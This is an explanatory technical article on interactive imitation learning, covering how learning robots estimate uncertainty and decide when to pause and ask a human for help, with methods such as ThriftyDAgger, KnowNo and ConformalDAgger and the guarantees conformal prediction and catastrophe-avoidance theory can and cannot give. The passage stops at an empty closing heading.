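# Testing whether a robot that learns from human corrections knows when to stop and ask

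## How a learning robot decides to pause and ask

In interactive imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task, the robot attempts it, and the person corrects the attempts as they happen. The demonstrations and corrections train a policy, the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. An intervention is a period in which the person takes control or supplies the correct action, and it becomes new training data. In some systems, the person watches throughout and steps in at will. In others, the robot works unwatched, estimates how likely it is to go wrong, and stops to request help when the estimate is too high. This frees the person for other work, which matters most when one person looks after several robots. But a safety decision then depends on an estimate that can be wrong. If the estimate is too low, the robot continues into a failure with nobody watching,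 and if it is too high, the robot interrupts people unnecessarily.

### One cycle of asking and learning

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated arm to pick up a ring and thread it over a fixed cylinder. They first trained a policy to copy 30 human demonstrations. The arm then attempts the task alone. At every timestep, the software estimates how unfamiliar the current state is and how likely the arm is to fail from there, and compares each estimate with its own threshold. If the arm wedges the ring against the side of the cylinder, for example, the failure estimate rises above its threshold, the arm stops, and a person at a keyboard takes over and frees the ring.

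During the takeover, the software stores each state and the action the person chose, and compares that action with the one the policy would have taken. Once the two agree closely and the failure estimate has dropped well below the level that triggered the request, the software returns control to the arm. A run (one attempt, also called a rollout or episode) ends when the ring is on the cylinder or time is up. Before the next run, the software retrains the policy on all the human data so far, updates the failure estimate to match the new policy, and recomputes the thresholds.

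Some systems leave the original policy unchanged. In the 2026 paper *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, the base policy keeps computing actions while a person is in control, but the robot doesn't execute them. A second network learns the difference between those actions and the person's. Later, when a classifier predicts that a person would have intervened, the robot adds the learned difference to the base policy's action.

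### Why copied demonstrations drift

The corrections are necessary because a policy that only copies demonstrations has seen only the states its teacher visited. Its first mistake takes it somewhere slightly different, where it has less to copy, so a second mistake is more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the effect as a bound. Let a policy disagree with the expert with probability ε per step, measured on the states the expert visits, and let a run last T steps with a cost between 0 and 1 at each. The total cost J then satisfies

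J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The extra term grows with the square of T because an error at an early step can spoil all the steps after it. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the term is 100, the same as failing at every step. Some problems do show growth of this order, so a sharper proof cannot remove the square.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, changes where the training data come from. The learner runs its current policy, the expert supplies the correct action for every state the learner reached, and the algorithm adds these pairs to all earlier data and trains the next policy on the whole. After enough rounds, at least one policy in the sequence satisfies

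J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′ + a constant,

where ε′ is the average error of the best single policy on the data from all rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. Growth is now linear in T, provided that u stays small. It does stay small when the expert can undo a mistake within a few steps. When a mistake is beyond repair, u can grow as large as T and the advantage over plain copying disappears. The same condition limits any request for help, since a person who takes over after an irreparable error can only watch the result.

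### Who decides when the person steps in

The original DAgger has no step for deciding when to ask, because the expert labels everything. Zhang and Cho (2016) pointed out in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this is tiring and unnatural for a human expert, since people do not steer well when their steering does not affect the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) added in *HG-DAgger* that when control switches between person and machine from step to step, the person feels a lag in the controls and begins to drive differently, which corrupts the labels.

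Kelly and colleagues' remedy was human-gated learning, in which the person decides when to intervene. On their test car, the expert took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it back with a button, and the learner trained only on the stretches when the expert was driving. The method requires the person to watch constantly, and Kelly and colleagues rule it out for settings where a person cannot quickly spot and react to danger.

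In robot-gated learning, the robot decides when to request an intervention. The idea is older than DAgger. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, built a learner that paused and requested a demonstration whenever its current state looked unfamiliar or its choice of action looked uncertain. It kept sensing while it waited, and resumed without a reply if a change in its surroundings restored its confidence. In a simulated driving task, it needed fewer demonstrations than when a teacher chose when to give them. The method also had a human-gated half, in which a teacher who saw a wrong action supplied the right one, because a half-trained policy generalizes too far and acts when it should ask. They judged these corrections critical to the final performance.

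Both forms remain in use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists expert labeling, robot requests and human takeover as separate routes, each with its own balance of coverage, safety and expert effort. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives the human's criterion three inputs: the state, the robot's proposed action, and the action the human would take. The robot's criterion has only the first two. This small formal difference explains much of the difficulty, because every score in a robot-gated system is a substitute for comparing the robot's action with the human's, which the robot cannot do until someone has taken over.

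### The main uncertainty scores

The simplest substitute is distance to known states. For a current state s and demonstrated states s₁, s₂, …, the score is

d(s) = minᵢ ‖s − sᵢ‖.

In Chernova and Veloso's method, the robot asks for help when d(s) exceeds three times the average nearest-neighbor distance within the demonstrations. The method also uses the confidence of the classifier that chose the action, because each measure catches cases the other misses. If the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle, far from any demonstration, and only the distance shows that the state is unfamiliar. Distance can't detect the opposite case, a familiar state in which similar demonstrations call for different actions. As Cai and colleagues point out, distance also works poorly when the state is a camera image, because closeness between raw images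 is only weak evidence that the situations are similar.

Disagreement within an ensemble scales better. The designer trains K copies of the policy, typically on different random resamples of the data, and measures the spread of their proposed actions. *CubeDAgger* (2025) gives the formula compactly:

ā(s) = (1/K) Σₖ aₖ(s),  σ(s) = √[(1/K) Σₖ (aₖ(s) − ā(s))²].

The copies choose similar actions near the training data, where they have all learned the same answer, but can disagree far from it, where no data constrains them. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) calls the variance among their actions "doubt" and lets the learner act only while doubt is low and its average action is close to the expert's. The paper's argument for using doubt as a safety signal assumes that experts avoid danger, so states missing from their demonstrations are more likely to be dangerous.

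The spread measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more data can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variability and remains however much data one collects. Menda and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on neural-network ensembles, note that networks trained to minimize squared error capture only the epistemic part. To include the aleatoric part, each network would have to predict a variance along with its action. If a teacher passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, squared error pushes every network toward the average, which is straight ahead. With enough data the networks agree on that action, so the spread is low even though the action is wrong. EnsembleDAgger avoids this problem by assuming that the expert mostly has one way of doing things.

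A third kind of score predicts the missing comparison directly. Zhang and Cho, in the method they named SafeDAgger, define the deviation of the policy π from the teacher π\* as

e(s) = ‖π(s) − π\*(s)‖²

and train a classifier, on states where the teacher's action is on record, to predict whether e(s) exceeds a limit τ. In use, the classifier needs only the robot's observation. Cai and colleagues train a related function on an initial batch of human-gated runs. It learns the value −1 for the action the person took and +1 for the robot's action wherever the two differ by more than a set margin, and the robot requests help when the predicted value is high. The common weakness is that equal differences do not carry equal danger. An arm moving through free air can deviate a good deal without harm, whereas the same deviation while the gripper closes on an object loses the grasp.

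Estimated risk of task failure addresses that weakness. ThriftyDAgger learns a function Q for the discounted chance that the robot, taking action a in state s and following its own policy afterwards, reaches the goal:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵏ · 1{goal reached at step k} ],  Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a).

The discount γ, 0.9999 in the experiments, makes late success count slightly less than early success. During training, the target for Q is 1 in a goal state and γ times the current estimate of Q at the next state everywhere else, so information about success spreads back step by step from the goal to the states that lead there. Risk can flag a bottleneck that the robot still handles badly even though the demonstrations cover it thoroughly. But risk depends on Q, which is learned and so is reliable only near the states it was trained on.

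### The ThriftyDAgger rule and its budget

An ask rule is the test that turns a score into a request. ThriftyDAgger combines ensemble disagreement, here under the name Novelty, with Risk. The robot requests help in state s if

Novelty(s) > δₕ or Risk(s, πᵣ(s)) > βₕ,

where πᵣ is the robot's policy. Novelty takes precedence, since the risk estimate deserves no trust in unfamiliar territory. Control returns to the robot only if

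‖πᵣ(s) − πₕ(s)‖² < δᵣ and Risk(s, πᵣ(s)) < βᵣ,

with πₕ(s) the person's action and βᵣ lower than βₕ. One alarm is enough to summon the person, while two conditions must hold to dismiss them, and the risk condition is stricter than it was on the way in.

Hoque and colleagues derive all four thresholds from data so that users don't have to choose them. The user sets only a budget α, the share of timesteps at which the robot should request help. The thresholds for requesting help, δₕ and βₕ, are the (1 − α)-quantiles of the novelty and risk scores on states the robot has already visited. With α = 0.01, each is just below the top 1 percent of past scores. The thresholds for returning control to the robot are the average action difference on the person's states (δᵣ) and the median risk (βᵣ). In the ring task, the measured rates were 1.15 percent for novelty requests and 0.79 percent for risk requests,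 against a target of 1 percent. Because the budget applies to each score separately, the total was 1.94 percent, nearly double what the user had set.

A budget of this kind is useful for planning staff time. It is no evidence that the requests come at the right moments. Let p be the share of timesteps at which the robot needs help, m the share of those at which it fails to ask, and f the share of the remaining timesteps at which it asks anyway. The request rate is then

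α = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Fixing the request rate α does not determine the miss rate m or the false-alarm rate f, and the share of timesteps at which help is needed, p, is usually unknown as well. Suppose a robot runs for 10,000 timesteps with a request budget of 1 percent and needs help at 100 of them. With a perfect score, it makes its 100 requests at exactly those timesteps. If random numbers replace the score, it still makes 100 requests but on average misses 99 of the 100 timesteps at which it needs help. If it needs help at 300 timesteps, even a perfect score misses 200, because the budget allows only 100 requests. The supervisor sees a request rate of 1 percent in all three cases. Conformal prediction also sets thresholds from held-out data, but it targets a stated error rate instead of a stated request rate.

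### Help needed against help requested

Judging an ask rule therefore takes two facts about each case: whether the robot needed help, and whether it asked.

| | Robot asks | Robot stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Help needed** | Justified request | Missed request |
| **Help not needed** | False alarm | Justified silence |

A request that arrives too late for help to matter counts as a missed request. Missed requests usually result from confident errors, in which the robot takes a wrong action while its score is below the asking threshold, although a robot sometimes recovers from such an error without help.

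Cai and colleagues give one example of each failure from a driving simulator. In the first, a car ahead turns sharply to the right and the human expert judges that a takeover is necessary, but the ensemble variance stays below its threshold. In the second, later in training, the agent handles a curve correctly, yet the variance rises above the threshold. Cai and colleagues hand-picked both examples for a paper that promotes a rival method, so the examples illustrate the failures but don't measure how often they occur.

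Measuring whether a robot asks for help when needed requires choosing a unit and defining "needed". Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, count whole runs. Their true-positive rate is the share of failed runs in which the alarm fires, their true-negative rate is the share of successful runs in which it does not, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Averaging prevents an alarm that never fires from scoring well just because the robot nearly always succeeds. An alarm in the last second of a failed run still counts as a detection, so they also report the average time of the alarm. In their tests on a physical arm, a person also judged whether the situation was still recoverable when the alarm fired.

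Once a person answers the robot's request and takes over, nobody can tell whether the request was necessary, because they don't see how the robot would have done alone. A shadow run avoids this problem. The software records alarms without acting on them, and the robot continues until it succeeds or fails.

### Three things to validate

The score, the ask rule and the handover can each fail while the other two work, and they call for different tests.

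A score should be higher for states or runs that end badly than for those that end well, and this can be tested before a threshold is chosen. The ask rule adds the threshold, which sets the balance between missed requests and false alarms. If the threshold is too high, the robot won't ask for help, even if the score is excellent. Hoque and colleagues ran SafeDAgger for comparison, using the threshold its inventors recommended, and report that it marks about 20 percent of states as unsafe. This demands far more of a supervisor than a budget of 1 percent.

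The handover covers everything from the request to the moment the robot resumes: whether the robot can wait safely, how long a person takes to arrive and understand the situation, and whether control goes back at a sensible point. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, express the cost to the supervisor as

B = L·C + D,

where C is the number of switches of control in either direction, L the time each switch takes, and D the number of actions the person performs. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20 time units. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as 30 actions, the totals are 620 and 140 for the same amount of teaching.

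SafeDAgger tends to produce a burdensome pattern of very short interventions because it uses one classifier with one threshold both to ask for help and to return control to the robot. A premature "safe" prediction ends the intervention almost as soon as it has begun. LazyDAgger uses separate thresholds for asking and returning control. During a takeover, it also replaces the classifier with a direct comparison between the robot's proposed action and the person's actual action. ThriftyDAgger adopted this design and added the risk condition. If its risk estimate is too low in some region, the robot can both fail to ask for help there and end an intervention too early.

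Most of this work assumes that the robot can pause mid-task. Chernova and Veloso state this assumption, as do Hoque and colleagues in *LazyDAgger*, and the simulator in the ring task froze until the person pressed the next key. An arm holding a ring can usually pause safely, but a moving car has to perform a maneuver to stop, and a test in a frozen simulator does not examine the timing of the handover.

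### Why retraining makes a threshold stale

Validating a threshold once is not enough, because these robots change every time they learn. A threshold is a cutoff on a score, and the scale of most scores depends on the policy. After retraining on new corrections, for example, the members of an ensemble may agree more closely almost everywhere. Their disagreement then rarely exceeds the old threshold, so the robot rarely asks, even if the action they agree on is wrong. Cai and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a fixed threshold keeps triggering requests in places the robot has already mastered. Retraining also changes which states the robot visits, so even an unchanged score would be applied to a different mix of situations.

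Designers have handled changes in the robot's policy in several ways. Zhang and Cho retrain the safety classifier after every policy update, because its labels record where a particular policy deviates from the teacher. ThriftyDAgger recomputes its quantiles after every run, which returns the request rate to its budget, but the miss rate remains unknown. HG-DAgger logs the ensemble's doubt each time a person takes over and sets its threshold to the mean of the last quarter of the log, because the policies corrected in the latest interventions are most like the final one.

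Recalibration takes robot time. To recalibrate three existing alarm methods in simulation, Li and colleagues collected 50 new runs after each round of learning. On the physical arm, they could collect only 20 runs per policy. They found calibration on so few runs "highly unstable" and left those methods out of the comparison.

Li and colleagues' own method computes its score without using the policy. A separate pretrained model takes the camera images and the written instruction and estimates progress on the task from 0 to 1. The robot asks for help if progress falls steeply within a short window of 75 steps or shows no upward trend over a long window of 225. Neither condition depends on the policy, so the settings stay fixed while the policy changes, but they still have to be tuned. Settings tuned on a single task lost between 1.6 and 7.7 percentage points of balanced accuracy, on average,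 when applied to other tasks, whereas settings tuned on three tasks together lost less than one point. The method is also slower to react by design. A robot that keeps missing its grasp can continue for several seconds before the long window registers a plateau, and a sharp fall in progress appears only after something has gone wrong. Li and colleagues therefore advise against relying on the method where the risk is high or a failure is hard to reverse.

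## What mathematical guarantees say about asking for help

Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to set a threshold with an error rate that the designer chooses in advance. Under stated conditions, this gives a guarantee about the next run, however poor the model that produces the scores. Tuning a threshold on past runs gives no such guarantee. Since 2023, roboticists have used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. A separate line of theory deals with irreparable mistakes, for which a low error rate is not enough.

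### Setting a threshold from held-out cases

In split conformal prediction, the most common version, the designer keeps some cases out of training and uses them only for calibration, which here means setting the threshold. There are N such cases, each with a known right answer. The designer also needs a score κ that is high when the model does badly on the right answer. For a model that gives a confidence to each possible answer, the usual choice is

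κ = 1 − (confidence in the right answer).

A new case has a score too, but nobody can compute it, because the right answer is unknown. Its likely rank can still be worked out. Suppose the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely, as it is when all of them come independently from the same source. Then the new score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks. If there are no ties, the chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score is

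P(κ_new ≤ κ₍ₖ₎) = k / (N + 1),

and ties can only raise this chance. To keep the error rate at or below ε, the designer takes the smallest k for which the fraction reaches 1 − ε:

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉.

With 19 calibration scores and an error rate of 10 percent, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. The threshold q is the 18th smallest score, and the new score has an 18/20, or 90 percent, chance of falling at or below it. The 17th smallest would give only 85 percent. The formula also requires at least 9 calibration cases for an error rate of 10 percent and at least 99 for an error rate of 1 percent. With fewer cases, k exceeds N, and the error rate can be guaranteed only by accepting every answer.

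For a new case, the software keeps every possible answer with a score of q or less. These answers form the prediction set, which contains the right answer in at least 90 percent of cases. If q, the 18th smallest score, is 0.78, the set holds every answer to which the model gives a confidence of at least 0.22. Suppose a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.41 to the metal one, both enter the set. If it gives 0.85 to the plastic bowl and 0.09 to the metal one, only the plastic bowl does. The model could also give 0.85 to the metal bowl, and then the set would contain only the wrong answer. The guarantee limits how often this happens but provides no way to recognize it when it does.

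### KnowNo and its trials

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses these prediction sets to decide when a robot should ask for help. Its method, KnowNo, works with a language-model planner. The model proposes four possible next steps, the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model assigns a confidence to each of the five. If the prediction set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the set to a person, who picks the right option or halts the robot if the right one is missing.

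If the person always picks correctly and the robot always executes the chosen step, the robot can fail at the task only when the right option is missing from the set, which happens in at most a fraction ε of cases.

In tasks with several steps, the steps are no longer exchangeable, because each situation depends on the robot's earlier actions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole sequence as one case and score it by the lowest confidence the model gives to the right option at any step. That score clears the threshold exactly when the right option clears it at every step, so the robot can apply the same threshold throughout without knowing what comes later. The calibration sequences assume that all earlier steps were correct, which may not hold when the robot is in use. But the robot leaves the correct path only when the right option is missing from the set, and the error rate already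 counts that event.

Ren and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, so their success and help rates are out of date, but their proof does not depend on the model. In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls under instructions that were ambiguous about names, numbers or positions. Across 200 trials per setting, with a target success rate of 85 percent, their method, KnowNo, came closer to the target overall than any other method tested. On physical robots, one arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's preferences over 50 trials, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until the confidences sum to a chosen level. Ren and colleagues tuned that level so that both methods planned equally well.

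| Robot and method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | tuned to match | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | tuned to match | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

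In the kitchen, KnowNo met its target for plans but completed only 76 percent of tasks, because the guarantee assumes flawless execution and the robot made mistakes carrying out its plans. The robot also asked for help more often than it needed to. It asked in 67 percent of kitchen trials, but the planner was right without help in 62 percent, so it needed help in only about 38 percent. In at least 29 percent of trials, therefore, the robot asked when the planner's first choice would have been right. Some of those choices were probably lucky guesses at an ambiguous instruction, so the requests were more reasonable than the 29 percent figure suggests.

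A weaker model meets the same target by asking for help more often. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, which was biased toward options D and E regardless of their content, the share of correct plans stayed at 87 percent and the help rate rose to 86 percent. Prediction sets are as small as possible on average only if the model's confidences match the true probabilities. Even then, minimizing the average set size does not necessarily minimize interruptions, because the robot asks once whether the set contains two options or four.

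Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to teams. Treating the team as one robot gives Sᴺ joint options for N robots with S options each, which soon becomes too many to handle. In their planner, the robots choose one after another, each with its own prediction set, so the user can see which robot is unsure. The guarantee again covers plans and assumes error-free execution.

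### What an average leaves open

The 90 percent in the example is an average over both the possible new cases and the possible sets of calibration cases. For a particular set of 19 calibration cases, the true coverage (the share of new cases whose right answer lies in the prediction set) can be well below 90 percent. In the standard case without ties, this coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. About one calibration set in ten gives coverage below 81 percent, and about one in a hundred gives less than 70 percent. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues found calibration on 20 runs so unstable.

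Ren and colleagues calibrate to a higher coverage than their target in case the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance. With 400 scenarios, calibrating to about 89 percent gives them 99 percent confidence that coverage will reach the target of 85 percent. Labeling the scenarios took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps.

The guarantee also averages over easy and hard cases, and more data does not help with that. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases are easy and 100 are hard. If the robot's set omits the right answer in 18 of the easy cases and 82 of the hard ones, the overall error rate is exactly 10 percent and the guarantee holds, even though the error rate on hard cases is 82 percent. This can happen because the rank argument treats all cases as interchangeable draws, whatever their kind, and errors may well be concentrated in the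 situations where help matters most.

The designer can partly fix this by calibrating separately for each kind of case, because the same argument then holds within each kind. But each kind needs its own calibration data, at least 9 cases for a 10 percent error rate and far more for a stable threshold. The designer also has to name the kinds in advance, which is hardest for unusual situations that nobody thought of.

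Exchangeability is a strong condition for a robot that learns. KnowNo's language model stays fixed, so its calibration scores remain valid as long as the instructions and surroundings stay similar. If a policy retrains on corrections, the guarantee no longer holds after each round of learning until someone collects new calibration cases. Moving the robot to another kitchen also voids the guarantee, and nobody can tell from the prediction sets that this has happened.

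### Which error the guarantee bounds

KnowNo's guarantee bounds the share of all cases in which the robot fails. A supervisor may care more about missed requests. If the robot needs help in a share h of cases, the guarantee allows a miss rate among those cases of up to

ε / h.

In the kitchen trials, ε was 0.15 and h was about 0.38, so the guarantee allowed a miss rate of about 39 percent. This bound weakens as the planner improves. If the planner's first choice is right in 90 percent of cases, the robot can meet a guaranteed error rate of 10 percent without ever asking for help. Its miss rate is then 100 percent, because it gives no warning before any of its failures.

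Alarms that monitor a whole run have a related problem. Suppose the designer records 19 successful runs, takes the highest uncertainty score in each, and sets the threshold at the 18th smallest of these peaks. By the rank argument, at most 10 percent of new successful runs will exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, because no failed run entered the calculation. Under the same limit, the alarm would miss about 90 percent of failed runs if they produced the same scores as successful ones, and almost none if their scores were much higher.

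To bound the rate of missed requests, the designer has to calibrate on failed runs. With 19 of them, setting the threshold at the second smallest peak score gives at most a 2/20, or 10 percent, chance of missing a new failure, provided it comes from the same source as the old ones. Failed runs are hard to collect on a physical robot, and they become scarcer as the policy improves. The threshold that limits misses may also lie below the one that limits false alarms. In that case no single threshold is known to meet both limits, and the designer needs a better score. Neither bound guarantees an early alarm.

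### Intervals that follow a person's corrections

A learning robot needs a method that tolerates change. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, start from quantile tracking, which drops exchangeability and adjusts the threshold after every observation. In one dimension, the robot proposes an action and surrounds it with an interval of half-width qₜ. Let sₜ be the distance between the robot's action and the expert's at step t, with a value between 0 and B. Let errₜ be 1 if sₜ exceeds qₜ, so that the expert's action lies outside the interval, and 0 otherwise. The update is

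qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + γ(errₜ − α),

where α is the desired error rate and γ the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, an error widens the interval by 0.09 and a success narrows it by 0.01. The changes balance when there is one error for every nine successes, which is the 10 percent wanted.

The proof needs only the fact that q cannot run away. When q is above B, no distance can exceed it, so each step counts as a success and q falls. When q is below 0, each step is an error and q rises. It follows that q stays within a range of length B + γ. Adding up all the updates over T steps gives

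q_T₊₁ − q₁ = γ Σₜ (errₜ − α),

and since the left side can be no larger than B + γ in either direction,

|average error − α| ≤ (B + γ) / (γT).

The right side shrinks toward zero as T grows, even if the data change in the worst possible way.

This update needs the expert's action at every step, and a person corrects a robot only now and then. Zhao and colleagues therefore introduce obsₜ, which is 1 if the robot sees the expert's action at step t and 0 if it doesn't, and pₜ, the probability of seeing it. Their intermittent quantile tracking uses

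qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ/pₜ) · obsₜ · (errₜ − α).

Without feedback, the interval stays as it is. With feedback, the division by pₜ enlarges the change to stand in for the steps that went unseen. If a person gives feedback at one step in five, each observation counts five times. Averaged over the chance of feedback, the factor obsₜ/pₜ equals 1, so the expected change is the same as with full feedback. For constant γ and p, the bound becomes

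|average error − α| ≤ B/(γT) + 1/(pT).

Zhao and colleagues build a learning method, ConformalDAgger, on this update. The robot asks for help when the interval grows beyond a fixed size. In their experiments, it asked more often after the expert changed strategy.

Zhao and colleagues state the bound for the actual error rate of any sequence, but their proof in Appendix C supports only a weaker claim. It averages over the random feedback and then drops the average in the last step, which is invalid. For example, with p = 0.2, γ = B/10 and a run of 20 steps, the robot has about a 1 percent chance of receiving no feedback, in which case the interval never moves. If the interval was too narrow from the start, the error rate is then 100 percent, but the stated bound allows at most 85 percent. The proof also holds the whole record of errors fixed while averaging over the feedback, although earlier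 feedback changes q and so affects later errors.

In a corrected version, the same argument bounds the expected error rate if the expectation is taken over the errors as well as the feedback, the step sizes are fixed in advance, and the chance of feedback at each step does not depend on whether the robot is in error at that step. The error rate in a single run can deviate further. With p = 0.2 and an error rate near 10 percent, random feedback alone typically shifts the rate by about 6 percentage points over 100 steps.

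The guarantee also depends on how the step size γ changes. The general form of the bound includes the sum of the sizes of all the changes in 1/γ from step to step. Zhao and colleagues' experiments set γ in proportion to the largest recent error, so it rises and falls with the data. The sum can then grow as fast as T, and the bound may not shrink at all.

Even under ideal conditions, the guarantee holds only over the long run, and robot tasks are short. The simulated task in the paper ends after at most 100 steps, and ConformalDAgger resets its intervals at the start of each episode. For T = 100, γ = B/10 and p = 0.2, the bound allows an expected error rate of up to 25 percent, compared with a target of 10 percent. After 10,000 steps, the excess over the target would be at most 0.15 percentage points, but no episode lasts that long. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are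 finite and rely on their experiments for evidence of practical value.

The ask rule is also limited because q depends only on past feedback, so the interval has the same width whatever state the robot is in. Entering an unfamiliar situation does not by itself make the robot ask for help. Someone must first correct it often enough to widen the interval.

### When people choose the moment to intervene

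Dividing by pₜ assumes that the software has the correct probability of feedback. If that probability is constant, a wrong value does little harm because it only changes the step size. A wrong value is a bigger problem when the probability depends on the robot's error, as it normally does in human-gated learning, where a person takes over because the robot is going wrong.

The size of the effect can be worked out. Let the person give feedback with probability p₁ when the expert's action lies outside the interval and p₀ when it lies inside, while the software assumes a constant probability. The interval settles where widening and narrowing balance:

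e · p₁ · (1 − α) = (1 − e) · p₀ · α,

with e the long-run error rate. Solving for e gives

e = αp₀ / (αp₀ + (1 − α)p₁).

If the target error rate is 10 percent and an attentive person corrects half of the errors but only a tenth of the other steps, the true error rate settles at about 2 percent. The intervals are then wider than they should be and the robot asks too often, which is inefficient but fairly safe.

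The opposite bias is dangerous. Errors may occur mostly during fast movements, when nobody can react in time, while feedback comes during slow, easy ones. If the person responds to 10 percent of the errors and 30 percent of the successes, the true error rate is 25 percent, two and a half times the target. The software cannot detect the excess errors because it has data only from the steps with feedback.

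Zhao and colleagues' robot trials did not test this assumption. Their interface prompted the person at random moments to hold the rate of human-gated feedback at 20 percent, which made the assumption true by design. The trials therefore do not show how the method behaves when people step in for their own reasons. The method also assumes that a person always answers when the robot asks.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

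The methods so far allow a certain rate of error. That is a poor target for a robot that can drop a glass or hit a person, because later successes do not make up for an accident. If each step has a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is about 37 percent.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor for help. At each step, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the action they would take. The payoff of a step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the goal is to maximize the product of all payoffs. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality one observes only whether a catastrophe happened. The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. As the number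 of steps grows, a good learner's regret goes to zero and it asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

The paper's first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which a learner asks for help shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. This holds for any learner. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and picks the safe action in each independently, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. There are far more sections than questions, so the learner has to guess in most sections.

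Small risks can add up over many steps. In one numerical example, a learner takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions, and each wrong action carries at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster. Even if every question goes to a new section, 90 percent of the sections remain unexplored, and the learner acts wrongly at about 450,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding disaster throughout is roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

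The positive theorem adds assumptions that exclude such an environment. The mentor follows one fixed policy, so they never change their mind. That policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples when mistakes are harmless. Depending on how simple the class is, the inputs may be arbitrary or must be spread out enough not to pile up on a few points. The last assumption, called local generalization, is that advice carries over to similar inputs. If the learner in situation x uses the mentor's action for x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most

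L · ‖x − x′‖,

where L is a constant.

Under these conditions, a simple algorithm achieves both goals. It gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random moments, and shifts weight toward the policies that agree with the answers. Before acting, it finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor chose the proposed action, and asks again if that situation is too far away. The weights limit the number of wrong actions, and the distance test limits how much damage each can do. The test resembles Chernova and Veloso's nearest-neighbor rule, but it counts only earlier situations in which the mentor chose the same action.

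Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to learners whose actions change the situations they face next, possibly permanently. They compare the learner with a mentor who starts from the same state and acts alone, so a learner that traps itself in a bad state early on adds to its regret at every later step. Their main theorem keeps the assumptions above and applies local generalization to how actions lead from one state to the next. Both the number of questions and the total regret then grow more slowly than the number of steps.

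*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that judges its options pessimistically and can learn from a mentor. For any event in a specified class that has never happened before, the agent can avoid causing it with a probability as high as the designer likes. The designer does not have to define which events are bad, and the agent still performs at least as well as its mentor. However, the agent can be computed only when its set of possible world models is very simple. Plaut and colleagues add in the 2025 paper that the reward guarantees in this line of work measure an agent's performance from whatever state it has reached, so they do not count any loss from reaching that state.

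All of these results are far from a working robot. In the 2025 theorem, the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly as

T^(−1/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If one ignores the constants, a learner in two dimensions asks at 10 percent of steps over a horizon of a million. The robot in Zhao and colleagues' simulation had an input of 12 numbers. With n = 12, the share over a million steps is 59 percent, and it takes 10²⁶ steps to bring it down to 10 percent. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions. They expect that a set of demonstrations at the start would improve them, since their learner begins with no knowledge at all.

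The harder problem is recognizing an unfamiliar situation. The algorithm has to compute exact distances in a representation where nearby situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and describe such detectors as a major open problem. They also cite a proof that without this link between nearby situations and similar actions, called local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for learnable policies and well-spread inputs. Camera images are a hard case. Distance scores already work poorly on them, and two pictures of a gripper near a glass may be almost identical even though the fingers will close on the glass in one and knock it over in the other.

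## Scoring alarms on recorded runs

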